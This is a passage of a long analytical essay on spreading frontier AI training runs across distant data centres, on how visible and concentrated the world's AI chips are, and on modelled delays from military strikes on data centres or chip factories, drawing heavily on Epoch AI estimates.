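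The test is still encouraging for dispersed training, since the 4 percent slowdown is within the 5 percent that Epoch AI allowed in its 10-gigawatt plan. But Nvidia, which sells the hardware, measured the result itself. The test also used only about a fifth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and less than a thousandth of the number in Epoch AI's plan. Nvidia's suggestion that such systems could eventually use more than 500,000 chips across several data centers is a projection.

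### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft is trying to do this with far larger sites. It opened its Fairwater data center near Atlanta in October 2025. By June 2026 it had finished the first data center at a sister site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The Russian trade outlet ServerNews reported that the Wisconsin site was running and connected to Atlanta. The two sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

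Each Fairwater site works as one cluster, with room for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fiber network, the AI WAN, that connects the sites to each other and to older supercomputers. Microsoft claims to have added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Network operators usually count each strand of glass separately, so a 700-mile cable with 200 strands would count as 140,000 miles. If Microsoft counts this way, it has added about a sixth of the fiber that Epoch AI's 23-site ring would need.

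Microsoft's claims about training are less specific. In the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job," and the company promises to finish jobs in weeks instead of several months. In its announcements, Microsoft doesn't name any model that it or a customer has trained across both sites, or give the link's capacity or a measured training speed. So far, the announcements establish that Microsoft has built the network, but the only evidence for how it performs in a frontier run is the company's own claims.

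"One job" may also mean something looser than one synchronized pretraining run. Microsoft's description of modern training includes pretraining, reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data production, and a developer could put each activity at a different site. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a division like the one in INTELLECT-2, with one data center updating a model and another using spare chips to generate attempts. Each chip in the second data center waited 7.8 seconds when all of them fetched the new parameters over the long link. When only the first pair of chips did so and the others copied from nearby machines, the pair waited 2.5 seconds and the others about half a second.

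Mark Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, says developers need to train across multiple regions, and "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because they have not reached Microsoft's scale. His claim is hard to judge from outside, but it is consistent with the possibility that the data centers used for earlier models were close together.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI is probably the main user of the Wisconsin site, but its public statements don't establish that it has trained one model across distant campuses. The best-known evidence concerns GPT-4.5. A page of notes on the model, *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, from a company video. He says the compute OpenAI needed was not available in one cluster, so "We had to go to multicluster training."

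A cluster is a group of chips on one fast network. Two clusters can share a building, so Tootoonchian's remark is good evidence that OpenAI learned to join separate networks but much weaker evidence that it connected separate sites. A speaker in the same video expects 10 million chips to work together on an AI system someday, but thinks its parts may not all communicate with one another, which would make the system easier to disperse.

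OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (May 2026) describes MRC, a new network protocol that the company uses at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using a failed path within microseconds. During one recent frontier run, engineers restarted four important switches without coordinating with the people training the model. The accompanying paper, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), confirms that OpenAI trained its latest frontier models on these supercomputers.

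MRC makes very large clusters more reliable and can connect about 131,000 chips with only two layers of switches, which strengthens the case for training on a single campus. It protects a training run against broken cables and switches inside a data center, but not against the loss of the building, and it does not address links between distant sites.

### Different pressures in China

Chinese developers may have stronger reasons to spread a training run across campuses. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 112,000 of the company's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site by computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

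A developer would therefore need about 14 sites like Horinger to match Colossus 2. Horinger's chips also use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Fairwater Wisconsin. Together, 14 sites like Horinger would draw 2.4 gigawatts, more than the capacity of any campus today.

According to *GeoPipe*, training across data centers lets developers draw on power from several places and use available chips that are already in different regions. Its test system used Huawei's training software and 64 Ascend chips spread over three data centers. Horinger has more than 1,700 times as many chips, so the test is weak evidence about whether a Chinese company could train a frontier model this way, or has already done so.

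Scarcity can also lead a country to concentrate its chips. A country with few advanced chips may be able to fit them all on one campus, where they would spend less time on communication. It would then have to choose between using the chips efficiently and spreading them out to protect them from strikes.

Governments also own supercomputers that they could connect in an emergency. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes using DiLoCo to train one small model on three supercomputers with different hardware and access queues. The sites synchronized every 1,000 steps, and communication added only 6 percent to the training time. Sites left the run four times without any data being lost. But the model finished with a worse perplexity, 34.7 against 28.2 for one trained at a single site, a much bigger gap than in Google's DiLoCo experiments. The paper covers only one model size and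 describes the benefit of such training today as operational rather than competitive.

### Single campuses keep growing

Companies have been learning to connect campuses while also making each campus bigger. In September 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with about 946 megawatts. By November Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Abilene site had about 824 megawatts, more than triple its capacity a year earlier.

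These figures are for the computing equipment alone, without cooling. They are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Companies plan to go much further:

| Campus | Planned power for computing | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 megawatts | 2028 |
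| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 megawatts | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 megawatts | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 megawatts | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 megawatts | 2027 |

Microsoft is therefore planning the largest single campus on the list while promoting training across several. That campus, in Wisconsin, was still far below its planned size in the summer of 2026, when Epoch AI put it at 369 megawatts.

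Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest campus has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a little more than tripled each year. It estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grows faster, about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, training runs would eventually outgrow any single campus, and companies would have to connect several.

That point may not come soon, because companies also use these campuses to serve customers and could devote a larger share of their capacity to training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run could need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. Fairwater Wisconsin alone should have 4.5 million by mid-2028.

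### Why a few giant campuses add few targets

A run on two campuses is harder to stop than a run on one, but the gain from a handful of sites is small compared with the gain from dozens. For a 100-day run attacked on day 50, with equal sites and survivors that continue at full efficiency, the delays would be:

| Number of sites | Delay if the attack destroys one | Delay if it destroys three |
|---|---|---|
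| 2 | 50 days | Run stops |
| 5 | 12.5 days | 75 days |
| 23 | 2.3 days | 7.5 days |

An attacker who can destroy one heavily defended campus can probably destroy two or three. A company also needs fewer campuses if each has more power. The five planned campuses in the earlier table would together have 9.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than the 7.4 gigawatts in Epoch AI's 23-site plan.

Different companies control those five, but a developer can use several that it doesn't own. Anthropic, for example, arranged to use Colossus 2 from June 2026, in addition to New Carlisle. That gives it chips at two of the world's three largest campuses, though it may never train one model across both.

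Counting buildings instead of campuses would exaggerate how dispersed these projects are. Epoch AI treats buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and it counts the several buildings of Colossus 2 as one site. This also makes sense for military purposes, because one satellite image can show all the buildings, one set of air defenses may cover them, and they may depend on the same power lines.

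The buildings on a campus may also share cooling. Each Fairwater site has a facility-wide system that carries heat from the chips to a giant chiller plant. At Atlanta, Microsoft left out on-site generators and battery backup for the AI chips because it expects the grid to supply power 99.99 percent of the time, or all but less than an hour a year. This is a sensible way to save money, but it lets an attacker stop the chips by cutting the power supply. Such damage would often be easier to repair than destroyed chips, so it might delay a run without ending it. To destroy the chips themselves, an attacker would need to hit every building.

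Epoch AI locates these campuses from company announcements, permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. A foreign intelligence service could surely do at least as well.

The technology may matter more for dispersal than the current number of sites. A company with software that can synchronize two campuses 1,000 kilometers apart can extend the network to smaller sites if it pays for more fiber and accepts more complicated operations. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centers below about 100 megawatts are harder for it to find, and that together they can use a significant amount of power.

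## Rented cloud capacity and mid-sized facilities

A government worried about strikes might avoid the giant campuses. Its developers could instead take over smaller existing data centers or rent chips in them from a cloud company. Most AI chips are outside the largest campuses, and a frontier training run would need only a few percent of the world's total, but other customers are already using these chips.

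### The world's stock of AI chips

In December 2025 Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide and about 300,000 at each of the largest sites, such as Amazon's at New Carlisle. On those figures, no site held as much as 2 percent of the total.

Later estimates revise both numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so only about 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's site-by-site table puts New Carlisle at 470,000 H100-equivalents by late December, which would be 3 or 4 percent of the running total.

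The world had roughly 35 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in operation in late 2026, based on Epoch AI's database of AI data centers. At the end of November, the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest sites have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If the others have slightly fewer per gigawatt because some of their chips are older, all 99 have about 16 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the AI compute in operation worldwide.

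The total of 35 million could easily be wrong, because Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for its coverage runs from 30 to 79 percent. The true worldwide figure could be anywhere from 20 to 55 million. But 35 million fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's expectation that the stock would roughly triple during 2026.

By the end of November, Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle to become the largest site again, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 4 percent of 35 million. The five largest sites together had about 14 percent.

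### Why the known sites look so concentrated

These shares seem to conflict with the assumption in strike models that a few dozen sites hold most of a country's compute. That assumption comes from two Epoch AI databases, which cover only part of the world's chips.

Epoch AI has two databases that cover part of the world's AI compute. Its database of AI chip clusters covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global cluster performance, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Its database of AI data centers covered only 26 percent of the world's AI compute in March 2026. For the data center database, Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and generally includes American sites only if they are expected to reach about 100 megawatts. Compute will look concentrated in any database that selects for large sites in this way.

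Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites at the end of May 2026 add up to about 7.3 million H100-equivalents at 37 sites. The ten largest sites had about 60 percent of that total, but at most 22 percent of the world's running chips.

The assumption is more plausible for the United States, where most of the known sites are. If the country has three quarters of the world's AI compute and all 99 sites are American, those sites would hold about 61 percent of American compute, and the largest few dozen might hold half. The other half would be about 13 million H100-equivalents, many times what one training run needs. So an attacker could destroy most of a country's compute and leave it able to train a frontier model.

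The databases support hardly any conclusions about China. Only three of the 86 sites that Epoch AI covered in September 2026 were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where China is building. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and hyperscale data centers in China in 2023. Most of them probably had few AI chips, but an attacker might still need to check them all.

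### Matching a one-gigawatt campus

Suppose a developer wants to replace a campus that has 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and the same mix of chips as Colossus 2. That campus would have about 1.18 million H100-equivalents. Running at 30 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 12 times the total used to train Grok 4.

With the same chips, the developer would need 50 sites of 20 megawatts, 20 sites of 50 megawatts or 10 sites of 100 megawatts. By the estimates above, the world has about 34 gigawatts of AI computing equipment, so any of these networks would use about 3 percent of it.

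Less efficient chips require more sites. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips, has about two thirds as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2. Huawei's site at Horinger, which has 170 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), has about 40 percent as much per megawatt. The expansion that Epoch AI projects for early 2028 would slightly lower that ratio.

Slow links between sites also increase the number needed. Extrapolating from Epoch AI's penalty for eight sites, M sites that use low-communication training need about M^0.195 times as much compute as one. Adding sites to make up for the penalty therefore makes the penalty itself larger. If M₀ sites would match the campus without any penalty, the number needed with it satisfies

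M = M₀ × M^0.195

M = M₀^(1/0.805) ≈ M₀^1.24

For 20-megawatt sites, M₀ is 50 and M is about 130.

In each cell below, the first number assumes fast dedicated fiber and the second assumes slow links:

| Chips similar to those at | 20-megawatt sites | 50-megawatt sites | 100-megawatt sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 50 / 130 | 20 / 41 | 10 / 17 |
| New Carlisle | 75 / 210 | 30 / 68 | 15 / 29 |
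| Horinger | 124 / 400 | 50 / 130 | 25 / 54 |

The numbers for slow links are much less certain than the others because they extrapolate from experiments with at most eight replicas of small models. Still, they are a strong argument for using fewer, larger sites where possible. With slow links and chips like those at Colossus 2, 20-megawatt sites would need 2.6 gigawatts in total, while 100-megawatt sites would need only 1.7 gigawatts.

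Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including chips. Building the 2.6-gigawatt network from scratch would therefore cost about $99 billion, compared with $38 billion for the campus. China would have more difficulty, because four hundred small sites with chips like Horinger's would need 8 gigawatts, almost 50 times what Horinger has.

A developer that uses existing data centers also has to work with whatever chips are there. H100-equivalents are only a rough guide to their performance because they compare theoretical peak speeds at one type of arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ. Chips from different makers need different software, and slower chips can hold up a synchronized run.

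Older chips provide less compute for the same power. In 2023 OpenAI's data centers had about 0.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, a little over half as many as in 2025. But a developer could leave out the oldest chips without losing much compute, because the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the compute at the end of that year was less than a year old.

Google already owns something close to the network in this example. At the end of May 2026, Epoch AI's table listed 13 operating Google sites, with 47,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents each and about 1.6 million in total. That total was more than Colossus 2 had six months later. Google mostly uses its own TPUs, and it has trained Gemini models across several data centers.

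Some of these 13 sites are close together, which may reduce the protection they offer. Papillion is a suburb of Omaha, and Council Bluffs is just across the river. All 13 are also on a public list. An attacker would have more places to hit than at a single campus but would know where most of them were.

### Competition for the same chips

Chips outside the largest campuses may already be in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading AI developers had access to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 40 to 50 percent of those running. The rest were used for tasks such as selecting social media content, generating images and running less advanced language models.

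Data centers' average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, partly because equipment sits idle. But a training run needs the same chips for months, so it can't make much use of idle hours scattered among thousands of customers.

Renting a million more chips on the open market would be difficult and conspicuous. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thinks buying by OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

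A leading developer could more easily reassign chips it already rents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the one-gigawatt campus in the example. It used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers. To put 1.18 million into a single training run, it would have had to stop nearly all its other research and reduce its service to customers. A company probably wouldn't do that by choice, but a government could order it in an emergency, or take chips from less urgent work elsewhere.

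The share of chips outside the leading AI companies may shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world's total. After five years, they have about four fifths. A government could then assemble a huge training run by giving orders to two companies, but if an enemy destroyed those companies' chips, it would find fewer elsewhere.

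### What renting hides

A cloud customer usually contracts for a number of chips or an amount of power, then runs its own software over a network. The provider owns and maintains the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all of their compute this way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers in 2026.

A cloud provider knows who is paying, which chips they have and how heavily they use them, but satellite images don't show any of this. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a data center, it sometimes can't tell who uses the site or what share they use, because the contracts are often secret. The owner of the chips may sometimes not know either. At the Helios site, for example, CoreWeave owns the chips and Microsoft uses them, and Microsoft has cloud customers of its own.

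An attacker usually wants to stop a particular project, so if a developer's chips are spread across rented sites, the attacker has to know which buildings, and perhaps which rooms, hold them on a given day. The developer can also move to another provider that has chips to spare. Intelligence about a rented site may therefore go out of date faster than intelligence about a campus the developer built for itself.

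Even a well-informed attacker who destroyed a shared data center would harm companies that might have nothing to do with the targeted project. Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as users of the Lake Mariner site in New York. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and its owner, SpaceXAI.

Rented chips may also be in a third country. One of the largest foreign sites in the database is DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. The database doesn't list a user for the site. If a Chinese developer rented those chips, the United States could destroy them only by attacking Malaysia. Likewise, a country that wanted to destroy chips used by an American company might have to attack a third country. G42 is building a data center in the United Arab Emirates for OpenAI, and Epoch AI expects it to have about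 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than any site has now.

Foreign hosting is also risky for the developer. The host government can inspect the data center, cut off its power or give in to pressure from an adversary. An attacker that didn't want to bomb Malaysia could threaten it with sanctions instead. A state trying to protect its most secret project would probably prefer to keep the chips at home.

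### Rules for cloud customers

Governments could learn more about rented compute through know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would require providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule for American cloud companies. It would have required them to verify foreign customers' identities and to report when a foreigner used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

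Controls on exporting chips don't automatically cover remote use, because a chip can stay in Malaysia while somebody in China runs software on it. In May 2025 the Department of Commerce warned that companies might need a license to supply chips, or to help a cloud provider, if they knew the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The warning was much narrower than a ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

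A developer can split a training run among several providers, a practice called compute structuring. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on know-your-customer (KYC) rules and on monitoring what customers run was too slow to deal with it. Transformer suggests that providers could share information through a government program, so that someone could piece together the full run.

Such a program would mainly help the government that ran it. American officials could require Microsoft and Oracle to report their customers, but Chinese officials would have to steal the records or recruit someone with access to them. KYC rules might even make a dispersed project somewhat easier to attack, because they would put information about rented chips in one place for spies to find.

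### How visible mid-sized sites are

Modern AI data centers are fairly easy to recognize from above. Epoch AI distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by the combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Permits for diesel generators can reveal how much backup power a site will have.

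However, Epoch AI usually learns about a site from a company announcement, a news story or another database before looking for it. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A mid-sized facility in an existing building might never be in the news, and nobody would need to clear land for it.

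Smaller sites also look more like ordinary data centers, and Epoch AI's database often omits those below 100 megawatts. The database lacks about 54 percent of the world's AI compute. If all the missing compute were in 50-megawatt facilities, there would be roughly 370 of them, and the 20 in the example would be about one in 18. Some of it must be in larger sites that Epoch AI has missed, so the real number of facilities could be quite different.

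Large sites can also be hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Its researchers also make mistakes with sites they can see clearly. They misidentified the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and first estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size.

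Intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI and can also use spies and intercepted messages, so they would probably find many of the sites missing from the public database. But finding out that a data center is taking part in a particular training run is much harder than finding a data center with AI chips, and better satellite images would not help much with that.

Chip sales provide another check, because a state can't hide a frontier project if it can't get the chips, and five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. But public estimates of those sales are too rough to expose one project. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. For the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, that would mean a range of 13 to 30 million, which is far wider than the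 1.18 million in the example.

A government with access to the sellers' records could do much better. The United States could ask Nvidia for its delivery records, but those would not show how many chips Huawei had supplied to a Chinese project, or necessarily where smuggled Nvidia chips had ended up.

Sites that train together also have to exchange data, and this traffic might reveal a divided run. But the machines in INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise such patterns. A foreign government would find traffic between two data centers owned by the same company even harder to interpret, because the company constantly moves data between them for ordinary reasons.

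### Monitoring by a regulator and by a rival

Experts who think dispersed training will stay easy to monitor, such as Heim and Pilz, are mostly discussing regulation. Their argument depends on few companies owning enough data centers to train this way, and ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

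Concentrated ownership is reassuring for an American regulator, who can demand records from all five companies, but it is much less useful to a rival planning a strike. It would make it easier for the American government to disperse a project, because a few companies could assign chips at dozens of sites they already ran. The rival might know the address of every site but not which ones to strike.

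The attacker could try to destroy every facility that might be involved, but it would then be attacking much of the country's cloud computing. Transformer reports that even dispersed data centers would be too big to keep secret. That is probably true of new sites with hundreds of megawatts, but knowing where the existing 50-megawatt facilities are doesn't help much with finding the 20 used for the training run.

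Kryś and colleagues also worry about "shutdownability," the ability to stop a dangerous model from training or running. A regulator can order a single data center to switch off, but a fully peer-to-peer network would have no operator to receive the order, because its machines would coordinate with one another. No training system was fully peer-to-peer when they wrote in 2025. A government project would probably keep a central command, so its own leaders could still stop it, even if a foreign government couldn't.

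Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to matter, because low-communication training lets developers spread out their chips but doesn't reduce how many they need. Slow links between sites make training less efficient, so a dispersed project needs more chips than a single campus. Restricting a rival's chip supply would therefore constrain a dispersed project more, and it would work even if nobody knew where the chips were.

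## Simulated strikes on dispersed computing power

An attacker who has found some of a project's sites still has to destroy enough of them to delay it significantly. The delay to a single training run is simple to calculate. The delay to a whole country's AI development also depends on how fast the country can replace its chips. A 2026 simulation suggests that even an enormous attack would probably delay superintelligence by only a few years.

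### Losing five sites out of 23

Suppose a data-parallel run across 23 equal sites would take 100 days, and an attack destroys five of them on day 50. Each of the 18 surviving sites still has a complete copy of the model, and together they have 18/23 of the original computing power, so the second half of the run takes

50 × 23/18 ≈ 64 days

and the model is finished two weeks late. To double the remaining time, the attacker has to destroy at least half of the computing power, which means 12 sites. On a single campus, one successful attack would have stopped the run.

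With low-communication training, 23 sites would need roughly 1.8 times as much compute, so the same run would take 180 days and reach its halfway point on day 90. These are the days still needed after an attack at the halfway point:

| Sites destroyed | No penalty | 1.8-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 |
| 5 | 64 | 115 |
| 12 | 105 | 188 |

The right-hand column slightly exaggerates the damage, because the compute penalty for spreading a run across sites shrinks when there are fewer of them. If M sites need M^0.195 times the compute of one, the speed of the run is proportional to M^0.805. Under that formula, the 18 survivors would need 110 days instead of 115, and the attacker would have to destroy 14 sites to double the remaining time. But a slower run gives the attacker 80 more days to look for sites and strike again.

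Sites of unequal size make the attacker's job easier. Suppose the five largest of the 23 have half the chips and the other 18 share the rest equally. Destroying the five largest stretches the last 50 days to 100, while destroying five of the others stretches them to only 58. Google's 13 known sites are this uneven. The largest had about 310,000 of the group's 1.6 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, so losing it alone would stretch 50 days to 62, almost as much as losing five equal sites out of 23.

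All these figures assume that the attacker strikes only once, that the surviving sites can still reach one another, and that the software immediately drops the dead sites and gives their share of each batch to the others. They also assume that the sites do not all depend on one power supplier or one coordinating program. Real runs have recovered less smoothly. The INTELLECT-1 team, for example, had to go back to a saved copy after losing a third of its machines simultaneously.

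Whether this protection justifies slower training depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that replacing a destroyed campus takes a year, and that an attack would destroy either the whole campus or five of the 23 sites. With the 1.8-fold penalty, dispersal adds 80 days whether or not an attack comes, and avoids about 340 days of delay if one does. It therefore makes the average finishing date earlier only if the chance of an attack is above 80/340, or about 24 percent. With dedicated fiber, dispersal adds only about 5 days, which lowers the threshold to about 1.4 percent. A government that thought a year's delay would make it lose the race might disperse its chips even if an attack were less likely than that.

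### What the strike model calculates

A country that loses a training run can start another, so a rival that wants to stop it from ever building superintelligence has to consider the country's whole supply of compute. A 2026 essay that simulates strikes on the United States and China assumes that a few dozen sites hold most of that supply. Its author thought that people debating MAIM had focused on whether states would dare to attack, without knowing how much an attack would achieve.

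The simulation has four steps:

1. It sets a target, the amount of effective compute needed for a milestone such as an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, or superintelligence.
2. It projects how much compute each country will have, using a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean for the world total and Epoch AI's databases for the distribution among sites.
3. It projects how fast software will improve, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, more compute leads to faster research.
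4. It removes some of the compute, calculates when the country now reaches the target, and compares that date with the original one.

Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given level of performance, then 10²⁷ FLOP with the new method are equivalent to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old one. This greatly affects the results, because researchers keep their knowledge of better methods even when missiles destroy their chips.

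Epoch AI's databases contain too little information about China, so the model starts from a separate estimate that China has about 14 percent of the world's compute. It lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming that the United States will have restricted China's chip imports, smuggling and remote rentals. China would then have fewer chips to lose, and an attack on the United States would have to hit many more targets than an attack on China.

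In the model, delay depends on the percentage of a country's compute that an attack destroys, regardless of how many sites the attacker has to hit. Losing 90 percent of a country's chips therefore causes the same modeled delay whether or not they are dispersed, although dispersal means the attacker must find and destroy more sites to reach that percentage.

The author estimates that a serious attack would have several dozen targets, including chip factories, and notes that a single target may contain several data halls or grid connections. That is probably too few for an attack on 90 percent of American compute. On rough figures for late 2026, all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database together hold at most 61 percent of it. The other 29 percent needed to reach 90 percent would be about 7.6 million H100-equivalents. If those were in 50-megawatt facilities, the attacker would have to find about 150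 such facilities. The total would then be around 250 sites, most of which are not identified on any public list.

### Minimal, medium and maximal strikes

The essay divides attacks into three levels. A minimal strike hits either the largest data centers or the chip factories. A medium strike hits both. In a maximal strike, the attacker also keeps destroying new data centers as they open. A country that has lost 90 percent of its compute then loses 90 percent of whatever it adds each month.

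Striking only the data centers causes little delay, even if it destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, because so many new chips arrive each year that the loss soon stops mattering. Striking only the factories can cause a delay nearly ten times as long if it happens early enough. A medium strike doesn't increase the maximum delay by much, but it remains effective later in the race. Maximal strikes cause by far the longest delays.

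Overall, the author suggests thinking of such attacks as causing delays of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

A much simpler calculation shows where this pattern comes from. Suppose a country's stock of chips triples every year, as Epoch AI expects the world's to do during 2026, and call the stock on the day of the attack 1. Without an attack, the stock after t years would be 3^t. If the attacker destroys 90 percent of the installed chips but deliveries continue on schedule, it is

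3^t − 0.9

and if the attacker destroys 90 percent of chip production instead, it is

1 + 0.1 × (3^t − 1)

After both attacks, the stock is 0.1 × 3^t, a tenth of what it would have been. The table shows how many months each attack delays a country in reaching a given stock.

| Stock needed, as a multiple of the stock on the day of the attack | 90% of installed chips destroyed | 90% of chip production destroyed | Both |
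|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | None | 25 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| 9 | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months |

When the country still needs nine times as many chips as it has, destroying the existing ones barely matters, but destroying the factories matters a lot. When it already has enough, the opposite is true. In the bottom row, the combined attack causes hardly more delay than the best single attack, but it works equally well in every row.

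Continued destruction is much more effective in the calculation because it compounds the cut in production. If the attacker cuts production by 90 percent and then destroys 90 percent of the chips that still arrive, only 1 percent of the planned chips survive, and the delay rises to a little over four years.

These figures leave out software improvements and the attacker's difficulty in finding new sites, both of which would shorten the delays. They also assume that nobody rebuilds the factories and that the surviving tenth of production continues to triple.

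Dispersal would hinder a maximal strike more than any other kind. The essay's projections assume that developers will keep putting most new chips in huge clusters, for the same commercial reasons as today. But its author expects an attack to lead the defending government to spread its leading projects across hardened facilities. If the United States then added 10 gigawatts a year in 50-megawatt facilities, the attacker would have to find and destroy about 15 new ones every month to maintain the 90 percent rate.

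### Chip factories as an alternative target

A country can spread its chips over hundreds of buildings, but the chips still come from very few places. According to the strike model's author, at most about ten plants make the most advanced chips or package them with memory. Destroying these plants would probably prevent more than 90 percent of AI chip production for years, even if the companies that supply machinery and memory escaped damage. Most of the effect would come from hitting two manufacturers, TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China.

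No arrangement of data centers protects against an attack on TSMC. In the 23-site example, such an attack would leave all 23 sites running but prevent the developer from building more. Like export controls, it would hurt a project that relied on low-communication training more than one on a single campus.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is more pessimistic about what a war could do to chip production. It points out that specialists at single locations make some of the machines and components that chip factories need, so replacing them could take many years. A war might also stop production without destroying anything. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, said the company's factories would not be operable if China invaded Taiwan. Trade sanctions could also cut off other inputs.

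Delays last many years in that account, but an estimated one to five years in the strike model. The two are compatible if the war comes early, before most of the chips needed for superintelligence have been made. The top row of the table shows that the same attack causes no delay if a country already has enough chips installed.

Chips already in the supply chain make the attack even less effective. If the factories had closed at the end of 2025, the world's stock of running chips could still have grown by a quarter to two thirds as owners installed chips they had already bought.

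An attacker therefore gains the most by striking the factories years before a rival approaches superintelligence, but that is also when the attacker has the least evidence that such a drastic step is necessary. China would have another reason to hesitate, because its developers use Nvidia chips made by TSMC, some of them smuggled, and destroying TSMC would damage its own supply.

It is uncertain how much China could slow production by less drastic means. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists how much China could slow chip manufacturing elsewhere among the questions that anyone pursuing a strategy of preserving America's lead would have to answer.

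### Handing the surviving chips to one project

The strike model assumes that after an attack, the government can give the leading company nine tenths of the surviving compute and of all new compute afterward. The company then stops serving customers and uses all its compute for AI research and development.

This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike if the government acts in the same month. After an attack on the chip factories alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could frighten the American government into centralizing its chips, which would speed up the project that China wanted to slow down.

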